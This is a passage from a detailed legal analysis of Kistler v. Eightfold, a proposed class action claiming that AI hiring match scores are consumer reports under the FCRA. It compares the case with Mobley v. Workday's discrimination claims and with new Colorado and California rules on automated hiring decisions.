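A class can't collect the $10,000 per person that Kistler and Bhaumik cite, which would come to $1 billion for 100,000 Californians. They say that an agency that breaks the ICRAA owes a person the greater of their actual losses or $10,000. But Section 1786.50 of the Civil Code, as Maatman and colleagues quote it, allows the $10,000 "except in the case of class actions". The plaintiffs quote the same provision in their complaint but omit those words without indicating it.

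A California class could therefore recover only its members' actual losses, plus punitive damages if the violation was grossly negligent or wilful. Those losses would be hard to prove. If 500 people applied for one job, at most one of them lost a salary because of the scores, and the lawyers would have to show which one.

Individuals can still claim the $10,000, as the tenants in *Yeh* did in more than 100 separate suits. A thousand such claims would cost Eightfold $10 million, as much as a federal class of 100,000 people at the minimum rate. A Californian with a good claim might do better to leave the class and sue alone.

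Another obstacle is section 1786.52 of the Civil Code, which bars an ICRAA suit against an agency while an FCRA damages suit over the same act is pending. Applied literally, it could force Kistler and Bhaumik to choose between their federal and California claims.

#### Time limits

Under the FCRA, a person must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself. Kistler and Bhaumik filed on 20 January 2026, so the nationwide class could reach back to January 2021 at the earliest. Anyone who applied after 20 January 2024 is in time. Those who applied between those dates are in time only if they discovered the violation on or after 20 January 2024.

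Most applicants probably didn't know anyone was scoring them, which helps them argue that they sued in time. But Eightfold could point out that its name appeared in some of the web addresses and that newspapers were writing about such software by 2023. If the judge thinks each person's knowledge matters, that adds another question whose answer varies within the class. The ICRAA also allows two years from discovery, and the Unfair Competition Law allows four years.

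#### Could the court order Eightfold to change?

The plaintiffs also want an injunction, a court order requiring Eightfold to stop the practices they object to. They say the harm will continue because Eightfold keeps their data and they are still applying for jobs. Most courts that have considered the question have held that the FCRA doesn't let private plaintiffs get injunctions. The judge in the Equifax case dismissed the borrowers' request for one.

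That leaves California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions but lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. Each of the tenants in *Yeh* had paid a $41.50 application fee, but they failed this test because the landlord had used the money to process their applications, as promised. Kistler and Bhaumik don't say they paid anything to apply to PayPal or Microsoft. Unless they can show some other financial loss, they are more likely to get new notices and access to scores through a settlement than through a court order.

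## Is this the first such case, and how does it differ from discrimination suits?

Kistler and Bhaumik's suit is probably the first to argue that an AI score for job applicants is a consumer report, though earlier FCRA cases involved online profiles of job seekers. *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action filed in 2023 against another maker of AI hiring software, alleges discrimination. It is in the same federal district and has gone much further, but its plaintiffs have to prove almost entirely different things.

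### How new is the claim?

The plaintiffs' lawyers at Outten & Golden call the case a "first-in-the-nation" proposed class action. Other legal commentators are more cautious. Ogletree Deakins, a firm that advises employers, writes in *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* that the suit "may be the first of its kind", and Fisher Phillips says it "could be the first". FindLaw calls it only "one of the first" to challenge AI hiring tools.

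The closest earlier case is probably the FTC's action against Spokeo, the website that Thomas Robins also sued. In 2012 Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle the charges. The FTC described the case as its first over the sale of internet and social media data for screening job candidates. Spokeo built its profiles from hundreds of online and offline sources, including social networks. The FTC said Spokeo sold subscriptions to recruiters from 2008 to 2010 and urged them to "Explore Beyond the Resume".

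The FTC accused Spokeo of failing to check who its customers were and why they wanted the profiles, ensure accuracy, or tell customers about their duties under the FCRA. Kistler and Bhaumik make very similar allegations about customer checks and notices in their federal claim. Spokeo's reply also resembled Eightfold's. *Spokeo to pay $800,000 in FTC settlement*, from the consumer group PIRG, quotes the company as saying it never intended to act as a consumer reporting agency. Spokeo settled without admitting a violation, so no judge decided whether it had broken the law.

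The Spokeo case supports the plaintiffs' allegations about social media better than it supports their argument about the score. Spokeo sold details such as hobbies, religion and photographs, and left recruiters to judge the person. Eightfold sells a rating but denies that it scrapes social media.

Job seekers had already used the FCRA against an online hiring tool in *Sweet v. LinkedIn*, though LinkedIn's search feature did not rate anybody. The disputed report in *Ernst v. Dish Network* did rate someone, as "high risk", but not by comparing the person's career with a job opening. Most parts of the Eightfold case therefore have some precedent, but their combination is new.

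*Kistler* is the first known class action to claim that software's rating of how well an applicant fits a job is a consumer report under the FCRA. There may have been earlier cases, because small suits and private arbitrations often go unreported. No court has yet accepted the claim.

Ogletree Deakins thought the suit could begin a new wave of class actions. No similar suit seems to have followed by early December 2026, perhaps because other lawyers are waiting for Judge Gonzalez Rogers to rule.

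### Mobley v. Workday

In Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report, Daniel Wiessner calls *Mobley* the first suit to broadly target the algorithms behind AI screening software. Wiessner adds that there have been few such suits, which experts attribute partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard with the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

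Like Kistler and Bhaumik, Mobley sued the software maker and not the employers. He alleged intentional discrimination by race and age, as well as disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it to. His main federal claims rest on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race; the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over; and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

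#### Can a software maker be an employer's agent?

Workday's defence, much like Eightfold's, was that it was a software vendor and that these laws did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him amend it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then supported him in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024), arguing that, on the facts he alleged, the laws covered Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer and an agent of employers. The EEOC took no position on whether those facts were true.

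On 12 July 2024, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agent theory in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The three laws define an employer to include its agents. The judge found Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of their hiring to it, because its software recommended some candidates and rejected others.

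Lin recognised that most software makers are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birth date and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. But a supplier could secretly design a tool to remove every graduate of a historically Black college. An employer that used it without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable unless the supplier was.

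Eightfold is closer to Workday than to the spreadsheet maker, because it trained the model that determines how much each part of Ana's career counts. This seems to weaken its "we only supply a tool" argument, but Lin was interpreting different laws. Under those laws, an employer's agent doesn't need to have "the purpose of furnishing consumer reports", so Eightfold could lose a case like *Mobley* and still win this one.

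Lin rejected the employment agency theory, reasoning that an employment agency finds workers for employers, while Workday only screened Mobley for jobs he had found himself. The same reasoning would hurt Eightfold if it tried to use the FCRA's exclusion for recruiters.

She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had alleged that Workday knew about its software's effects, but a plaintiff must show that the defendant *intended* them. The disparate impact claims survived, mainly because so many employers in different industries had rejected him and all of them used Workday.

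#### The age collective

In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onward and "were denied employment recommendations". People have to opt in to a collective, whereas a damages class normally includes everyone who does not opt out.

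Lin defined a denied recommendation in three parts:

1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. Workday passed the result to the employer, or its software rejected the applicant automatically.

Candidate Skills Match, one of the features at issue, is roughly equivalent to the Match Score. It compares the skills in an application with those in a job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin left the parties to work out whether a rating below "strong" counted as a denial.

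Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period, so the collective could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."

Her approach to standing was also generous. Applicants can seek an order against the software if a biased tool made them compete on unequal terms and they intend to apply again. They need not show that they were qualified or would have got the job. Kistler and Bhaumik can't easily use this argument, because if Eightfold scored everybody without notice, the applicants were all competing on the same terms.

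#### Delays, age and California law

Mobley's lawyers had until 16 January 2026 to ask the court to certify a class on the other claims. A week before the deadline, they asked for six more months, blaming Workday for handing over evidence late, according to an order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Judge Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel". Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reports that the lawyers disputed this and said the AARP Foundation, a charity for older people, might join them.

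On 6 March 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims for age discrimination, although two federal appeals courts have held that they can't. According to HR Dive (2026), she found the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive under *Skidmore*, the test that also applies to the CFPB's withdrawn circular. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately, but the Ninth Circuit could still reverse it later.

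In June, Lin let the plaintiffs sue under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act even if they lived and applied for jobs elsewhere, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that she also held Workday directly liable under that law for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable. She was still assuming that the allegations were true. Eightfold is also based in California, so out-of-state applicants suing it for discrimination could probably use the same argument.

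In the June ruling, Lin also revived a disability claim by a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer, after the plaintiffs alleged that the screening software could detect signs of illness such as medical leave and employment gaps. The lawyer Heather Bussing had earlier doubted, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, that such software would reveal either condition.

#### Who can see the bias tests?

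A ruling on evidence in May 2026 may have hurt the plaintiffs more than any of this helped them. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done to get legal advice, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Beeler did not think Workday had given up the protection by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

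Eightfold has published results of its bias audits, so it could hardly claim that those results are confidential. It might be able to claim confidentiality for any private tests its lawyers ran.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over data on its customers' applicants. Workday's contracts let it release such data under a court order. In 2025 Lin had thought this term would probably let Workday identify people who should be notified of the collective action, but Beeler held that it did not give Workday legal control of the data. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

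Kistler and Bhaumik could also have trouble getting records from Eightfold. Its contract terms call the employer the "controller" of applicants' personal data, and Eightfold could use those terms to argue that PayPal must produce Kistler's profile. But their lawyers could start with the two women's records, while Mobley's lawyers need data on thousands of people to show disparate impact.

#### Workday's attempt to break up the case

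On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify any class and to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises both filings. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday makes four main arguments:

- The plaintiffs challenge three different features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.
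- There is no evidence that Workday's AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 at all.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and would not give an opinion on causation.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that switched on one of the features as at nearly 500 that did not.

The argument about the expert looks the most serious, because it is hard to prove that software disadvantages people over 40 without knowing who is over 40. The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds. Most job applications fail, so individual stories could easily look the same at both groups of employers even if the software moderately reduced older people's chances.

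Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Her decision won't bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but Eightfold will surely quote it if she accepts that customers' different settings make a single case impossible.

### What each side has to prove

CDF Labor Law says most AI lawsuits are about bias and this one is about privacy. That is roughly right, though Kistler and Bhaumik's federal claim is about missing paperwork. The table compares that claim with Mobley's disparate impact claims.

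| | *Mobley v. Workday* | *Kistler v. Eightfold* |
|---|---|---|
| What must the plaintiffs prove? | The software disadvantages a protected group and causes the disparity | Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, its scores are consumer reports, and it skipped required steps |
| Does the company's state of mind matter? | No | Yes, because statutory damages require a wilful violation |
| What is the main evidence? | Statistics on many applicants, including their age, race, sex or disability | Contracts, employer certifications and the data behind the scores |
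| Whom can the software harm, legally speaking? | People in a group that it disadvantages | Anyone it scores, including people who get the job |
| Who can be liable? | The employer, and the software maker if it is an agent | The software maker and the employer, each for its own duties |
| What could a win bring? | An order to change the software, and damages for individuals | $100 to $1,000 each, possibly punitive damages, but probably no federal order to change anything |

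Mobley's legal theory is more established, but his evidence is harder to get. Judges have heard disparate impact cases for decades, and Lin has already decided that the laws can cover a software maker. His lawyers must show what the software did to large groups of people, using data that Workday and its customers are reluctant to hand over. Even then, a defendant can generally try to justify a disparity, for example by showing that the practice is related to the job.

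Kistler and Bhaumik have the opposite problem. If Eightfold never asked employers for certifications, a few documents or one honest answer could prove it, but persuading a judge that the FCRA required those certifications is harder. If it did, Eightfold could not defend itself by showing that its scores predict success well.

Neither group can currently expect much help from federal agencies, though private plaintiffs can still sue under both theories. The CFPB has withdrawn its circular on hiring scores. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, and that the EEOC deleted guidance it had cited in support of Mobley.

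### Fair scores without notice, and biased scores with it

Suppose 1,000 people apply to Ana's bank, half under 40 and half over, and the recruiter reads only applications with at least 3.5 stars. If 200 people in each age group reach that score, the impact ratio is 1 and the software passes the bias test.

Assuming a Match Score is a consumer report, Eightfold would still have broken the FCRA 1,000 times if nobody told the applicants about the scores and the bank gave no certification. Those violations would include the 400 people whose applications the recruiter read. The FCRA's duties apply when a company supplies a report, whether or not the report treats groups equally.

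Now suppose Eightfold and the bank follow every step the FCRA requires, but this time 200 of the younger applicants (40 percent) and only 120 of the older ones (24 percent) score at least 3.5. The impact ratio is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60, well below the usual warning level of 0.80.

The older applicants could sue for age discrimination, and the FCRA paperwork would be no defence. The FCRA's dispute procedure would not help them much. If the model lowers applicants' scores because they graduated in 1995, as Mobley did, an investigation would only confirm the date. The employer must also certify under the FCRA that it will not use the report in violation of equal employment laws, so Congress plainly expected those laws to apply as well.

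The law firm Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* describes the two kinds of claim as potentially complementary, and Workday's November filings suggest how. Workday says most members of the age collective cannot show that its AI scored them. If the FCRA covered such scores, applicants would have notices and copies of reports to prove they were scored. But they would still need other applicants' results to prove discrimination, and the FCRA gives each applicant access only to her own file.

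## What would change for applicants, employers and software makers?

If Kistler and Bhaumik won completely, applicants would be told about hiring scores and could see and dispute the information behind them. Employers could still use the scores and would not have to read every application. How far these rights extended would depend on whether courts applied the FCRA to hiring scores generally, only to scores that use outside data, or not at all. Other judges would not have to follow a ruling by Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but employers and suppliers would probably react to it well before an appeals court reviewed it.

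### If the FCRA covers these scores generally

The bank would need Ana's permission to see her score and would have to send her the report before rejecting her because of it. The report would presumably contain the score and short explanations that the recruiter can see. Ana might not tell from these that the software had missed her three years of financial modelling, so she would also have to ask Eightfold for her file.

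The FCRA would entitle Kistler to a report but not to advice on how to get a better one, which may be less than she hopes for. LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for “Gatekeeping” Resumes* (2026) quotes her interview with The New York Times: "They're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue."

A large employer would have to send a great many reports. Morgan Stanley's auditors counted 956,931 applications in a year. If the bank rejected 80 percent of them because of low scores, it would have to send about 766,000 copies a year, or 2,100 a day. Software could send them cheaply, but handling disputes would cost more. If one in a hundred of those applicants disputed something, Eightfold would have to conduct about 7,700 investigations a year for this customer alone.

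The simplest way to comply might be to show all applicants their scores and their rights as soon as the software scores them. Employers would then have provided the required copy of the report before any rejection, and applicants could report mistakes while the job was still open. Employers might dislike this, because applicants could rewrite their CVs until their scores went up.

A supplier could accept the Act and build the permissions and certifications into its product, as background-check companies already do. If it wanted to stay outside the Act, it would have several options:

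- It could remove the rating and only organise the applications. Its legal position would improve, but it would lose the feature that recruiters pay for.
- It could hand over a program for the employer to train and run on its own computers. The supplier would then have a much better claim to be selling only a tool.
- It could rewrite its contracts to call itself the employer's agent. This would probably achieve little if courts had already decided that scoring applicants for an employer is enough.

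Employers could also stop buying specialised scores and ask a general-purpose language model to rate the CVs. The model's maker would look much less like a consumer reporting agency, because it does not sell the model specifically for assessing applicants. Eightfold's own researchers found that such models ranked candidates less accurately than Match Score, though newer ones may do better. A broad ruling could push some employers towards tools that nobody has audited for hiring, and applicants to those employers would gain no rights under the FCRA.

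### If it covers them only when outside data are added

Under this narrower rule, Ana's rights would depend on how the bank had set up the software. If her profile included an outdated job title Eightfold had taken from another website, she would get the notice and the copy, and could dispute the title. If the software used only her CV, she would get none of this. The software missed her three years of financial modelling because it misread her CV, so the rule would leave that mistake without a remedy under the FCRA.

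Ana would also have trouble finding out which rule applied to her, because if she received no notice, it could mean either that the bank used no outside data or that it ignored the law.

Employers would need to know exactly which sources their software used, and would probably want the supplier to guarantee those sources in the contract. Only employers whose software used outside data would have to send the FCRA documents.

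Suppliers could avoid the Act fairly easily by switching off the outside sources. They could also invite applicants to import their own LinkedIn profiles, so that the information came from the applicants. It would be riskier if the employer connected its own LinkedIn account, since a court might still treat LinkedIn as an outside source.

Eightfold might not lose much accuracy by giving up outside data, since Match Score did well without it in a test by the company's researchers. Applicants would gain some privacy if suppliers stopped collecting data about them, even if none of them received a notice.

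Courts would still have to decide whether a model uses "outside data" when it is trained on other people's careers. If it does, most specialised scoring software would be covered, and this outcome would differ little from general coverage.

### If it does not cover them

If the courts accept Eightfold's argument, Ana will have no right under the FCRA to see or dispute her score, and the bank can reject her without sending her a report. The Act will still apply if the bank orders a criminal-record check. But employers usually order those checks late in the process, so the Act will protect applicants who reach that stage but not those already eliminated by the ranking.

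Eightfold would have little reason to redesign its product. It would still need to be careful when moving data between customers, because a ruling based on employers' internal use might not cover that. California's courts could also read the ICRAA more broadly than federal judges read the FCRA.

### What does it mean to correct a score?

Section 1681i of the FCRA lets a person dispute the "completeness or accuracy" of an item in her file. How well a dispute works for a Match Score depends on what she thinks is wrong.

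#### A wrong fact

The three years missing from Ana's profile are the easiest error to correct, because Eightfold can compare the profile with her CV and add them. The FCRA's dispute rights plausibly cover any such error in a stored profile, whether the information came from her CV or from another website.

Correcting the fact would not change Ana's score until the software ran again. To find out how much the mistake had lowered her score, Eightfold would have to use the same version of the model, with the same job description and ideal candidates. If it had retrained the model in the meantime, Ana could not tell how much of the change in her score came from the correction. The FCRA requires a report based on the revised file but doesn't specify how to recalculate a score.

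She could also win the dispute without changing the score the recruiter sees. If the correction raised her estimated chance of success only from 62 to 64 percent, her score would go from 3.1 to 3.2 before rounding, and the recruiter would still see a 3. If Eightfold could not verify a job title and deleted it, her score could even fall, because the model might score the gap lower than the outdated title.

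#### A wrong inference from correct facts

Suppose Ana's profile correctly says that she works for a retailer, and the software predicts that she will next join another retailer. She thinks this is absurd, because she has just applied to a bank. Suppose also that without this prediction her chance would be 66 percent, which converts to 3.3 and rounds to 3.5. The recruiter would then have opened her application, so the prediction hurt her as much as the missing years did.

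Some inferences are claims about the present. If the software infers from Ana's recent jobs that she can no longer build a financial model, she can prove otherwise by producing one she built last month. The FCRA plausibly covers such an inference if Eightfold stores it in her file, because evidence can show it is false.

Nobody, however, can verify a forecast of Ana's next employer within the 30 days that the Act allows for an investigation. An agency must delete information that it cannot verify, so on a literal reading any applicant could have any forecast deleted just by disputing it. A court is unlikely to go that far, and would more probably require Eightfold to check that it had used the right facts and calculated the forecast properly. Ana might not even learn of the forecast, because the Act exempts "predictors" from disclosure.

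If the model regularly underestimates how many people move from retailers to banks, the duty to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy fits the problem better than an individual dispute does. But Ana could not see the pattern from her own file.

#### A low ranking

Finally, suppose the facts are right and the model works as well as anyone could expect, but Ana thinks her years in accountancy should count for more. This is a disagreement about what makes a good analyst, and the FCRA almost certainly doesn't let her change the score because of it. She could add a short statement to her file, but a recruiter who reads only applications with at least 3.5 stars would never see it.

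Ana needs somebody at the bank to read her application and reconsider. The FCRA does not require that, but some newer state laws do in certain circumstances.

### What do newer state laws provide?

#### Colorado

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets a rejected applicant have "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data" corrected, but does not require the employer to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If Ana's bank were hiring in Colorado, she could have the missing years added but could not demand a new forecast or a higher score.

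She could, however, ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply defer to the software. A review would help if the software had made a bad inference or given her a ranking she disagreed with. But the bank has to offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 500 applicants for one job may say that reviews don't meet that standard.

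The law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, which includes ranking or scoring people in a way that affects the result. The employer must give notice before using the software, and a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting Ana, the bank would have to explain what part the software played and how she could find out the software's name, its developer and the sources of her data. The required disclosures do not include the score itself, although Ana might get it by requesting her personal data.

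If the FCRA also applied, the bank would have to send her a copy of the report before rejecting her and the Colorado explanation afterwards. Colorado's law lets lenders use their federal notices if those also meet its own requirements, but it has no such rule for employers.

Colorado's law requires suppliers to tell employers which categories of data they used to train the software, what its known limitations are, and how to carry out a human review. Neither suppliers nor employers can use a contract to make the other pay for their own part in unlawful discrimination. The law does not apply to software that only organises information for a person to review and produces no score, ranking or inference that influences the decision. A supplier that removed its ratings to avoid the FCRA might therefore avoid Colorado's law as well.

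Applicants can't sue under Colorado's new law because only the attorney general can enforce it. The attorney general must normally give companies 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The law expressly preserves people's existing rights under federal law, so the FCRA would still matter in Colorado.

The governor signed the law on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. In October the attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that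 this promise is not binding, and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules come out. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

#### California's privacy rules

California's privacy rules could give Ana better access to her score. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations* gives January 2026 as the effective date for the rules as a whole. The duties on automated decisions start a year later, on the same day as Colorado's law, according to *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's (2026) comparison of the two states.

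Applicants could find out the specific output about them and how the employer used it. According to Littler, the employer must explain the software's purpose and which categories of information affect the result before collecting applicants' data. The rules on automated decisions do not mention correction, but the state's general privacy law gives people a right to correct their data.

These rights apply only if the software substantially replaces human decision-making, and Littler advises that employers can avoid the rules through adequate human review. The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision. A recruiter who stops reading at 3.5 stars has not done this for Ana, so she has a good argument that the rules cover her rejection. If the bank avoided the rules by having somebody read her application properly,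 she would have no right to see her score, but she would get much of what she wanted.

Where the rules apply, the employer must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. Neither is required for hiring software that solely assesses a person's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Eightfold's customers might struggle to use this exception, because a Match Score largely predicts whom recruiters will choose. Applicants cannot enforce these rules themselves, because California's privacy law lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

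#### California's employment rules

California's separate employment rules, in force since October 2025, concern discrimination. The California Civil Rights Department's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated Decision Systems* (2025) defines an employer's "agent" to include anyone who screens applicants on the employer's behalf, even if partly through an automated system. This definition could easily include Eightfold.

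Squire Patton Boggs' *California Employers Face New Challenges for HR Data Processing* says employers must test for bias or take other measures against it, and keep records for four years. California's rules give no right to opt out or appeal. An applicant can sue for discrimination under the state's employment law, and the records could be valuable evidence, but she cannot use these rules to have a wrong job title corrected.

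| Law | Notice | Access | Correction | Can an applicant sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRA, if it applies | A separate document before the employer gets the score | A copy before a rejection based on the score, and most of the file on request | Facts and perhaps some inferences | Yes |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | A public notice before use, and an explanation after a rejection | The software's role and the sources of data | Facts, but not scores or predictions | No |
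| California's privacy rules | Before the employer collects the data | The score and how the employer used it | Through the state's general privacy law | No |
| California's employment rules | None | None | None | Yes, for discrimination |

In these two states, some applicants will soon be able to learn about their scores even if Eightfold wins. If they want to sue because they had no notice or no chance to correct a mistake, they will still need the FCRA or the ICRAA.

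### Should courts or legislators decide?

Kistler and Bhaumik's lawyers say existing protections cover AI hiring tools. An April 2026 Bloomberg Government article similarly argues that FCRA duties can apply when consumer report data influence a hiring decision, whether a recruiter or a machine learning model makes it.

The best reply is that this assumes the data are a consumer report, which Eightfold disputes. The FCRA's procedures also fit some parts of a score badly. Legislators can separate facts from predictions, as Colorado's did, and give companies time to prepare, whereas a court must apply the Act as it stands, possibly awarding damages for applications made years earlier. Those damages are less unfair because the violation must be wilful.

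The trial lawyer Jon Polenberg argues in TechTarget that judges should not stretch an old statute to fill gaps, and that legislatures can write rules for modern systems. He wants the court to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled how the system ran.

Those are sensible questions, but they are largely about facts. Polenberg points out that Eightfold's marketing is not sworn evidence and does not describe every customer's setup, so his test supports gathering evidence more than dismissing the case now. It also isn't obvious that the plaintiffs are stretching the law's meaning. Congress chose the words "assembling or evaluating", and a judge has to decide what they cover, even if a newer law would handle AI hiring scores better.

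Waiting for legislators also has drawbacks. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that covered AI in hiring. In a statement quoted by HR Dive, he objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even harmless tools. *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Hale, 2026) reports that he signed a new version a year later. But *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes that version as covering firing and discipline, so it does little for job applicants. Colorado replaced its original AI law before that law took effect.

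Polenberg is right that legislators could write better rules for correcting a score, but that isn't a good reason for the court to read the FCRA narrowly, because Congress can change the law whichever side wins. If the plaintiffs win, Eightfold and its customers can ask Congress for an exemption. Companies the size of Microsoft are much better placed to get one than rejected applicants would be to get a new right if the plaintiffs lose.
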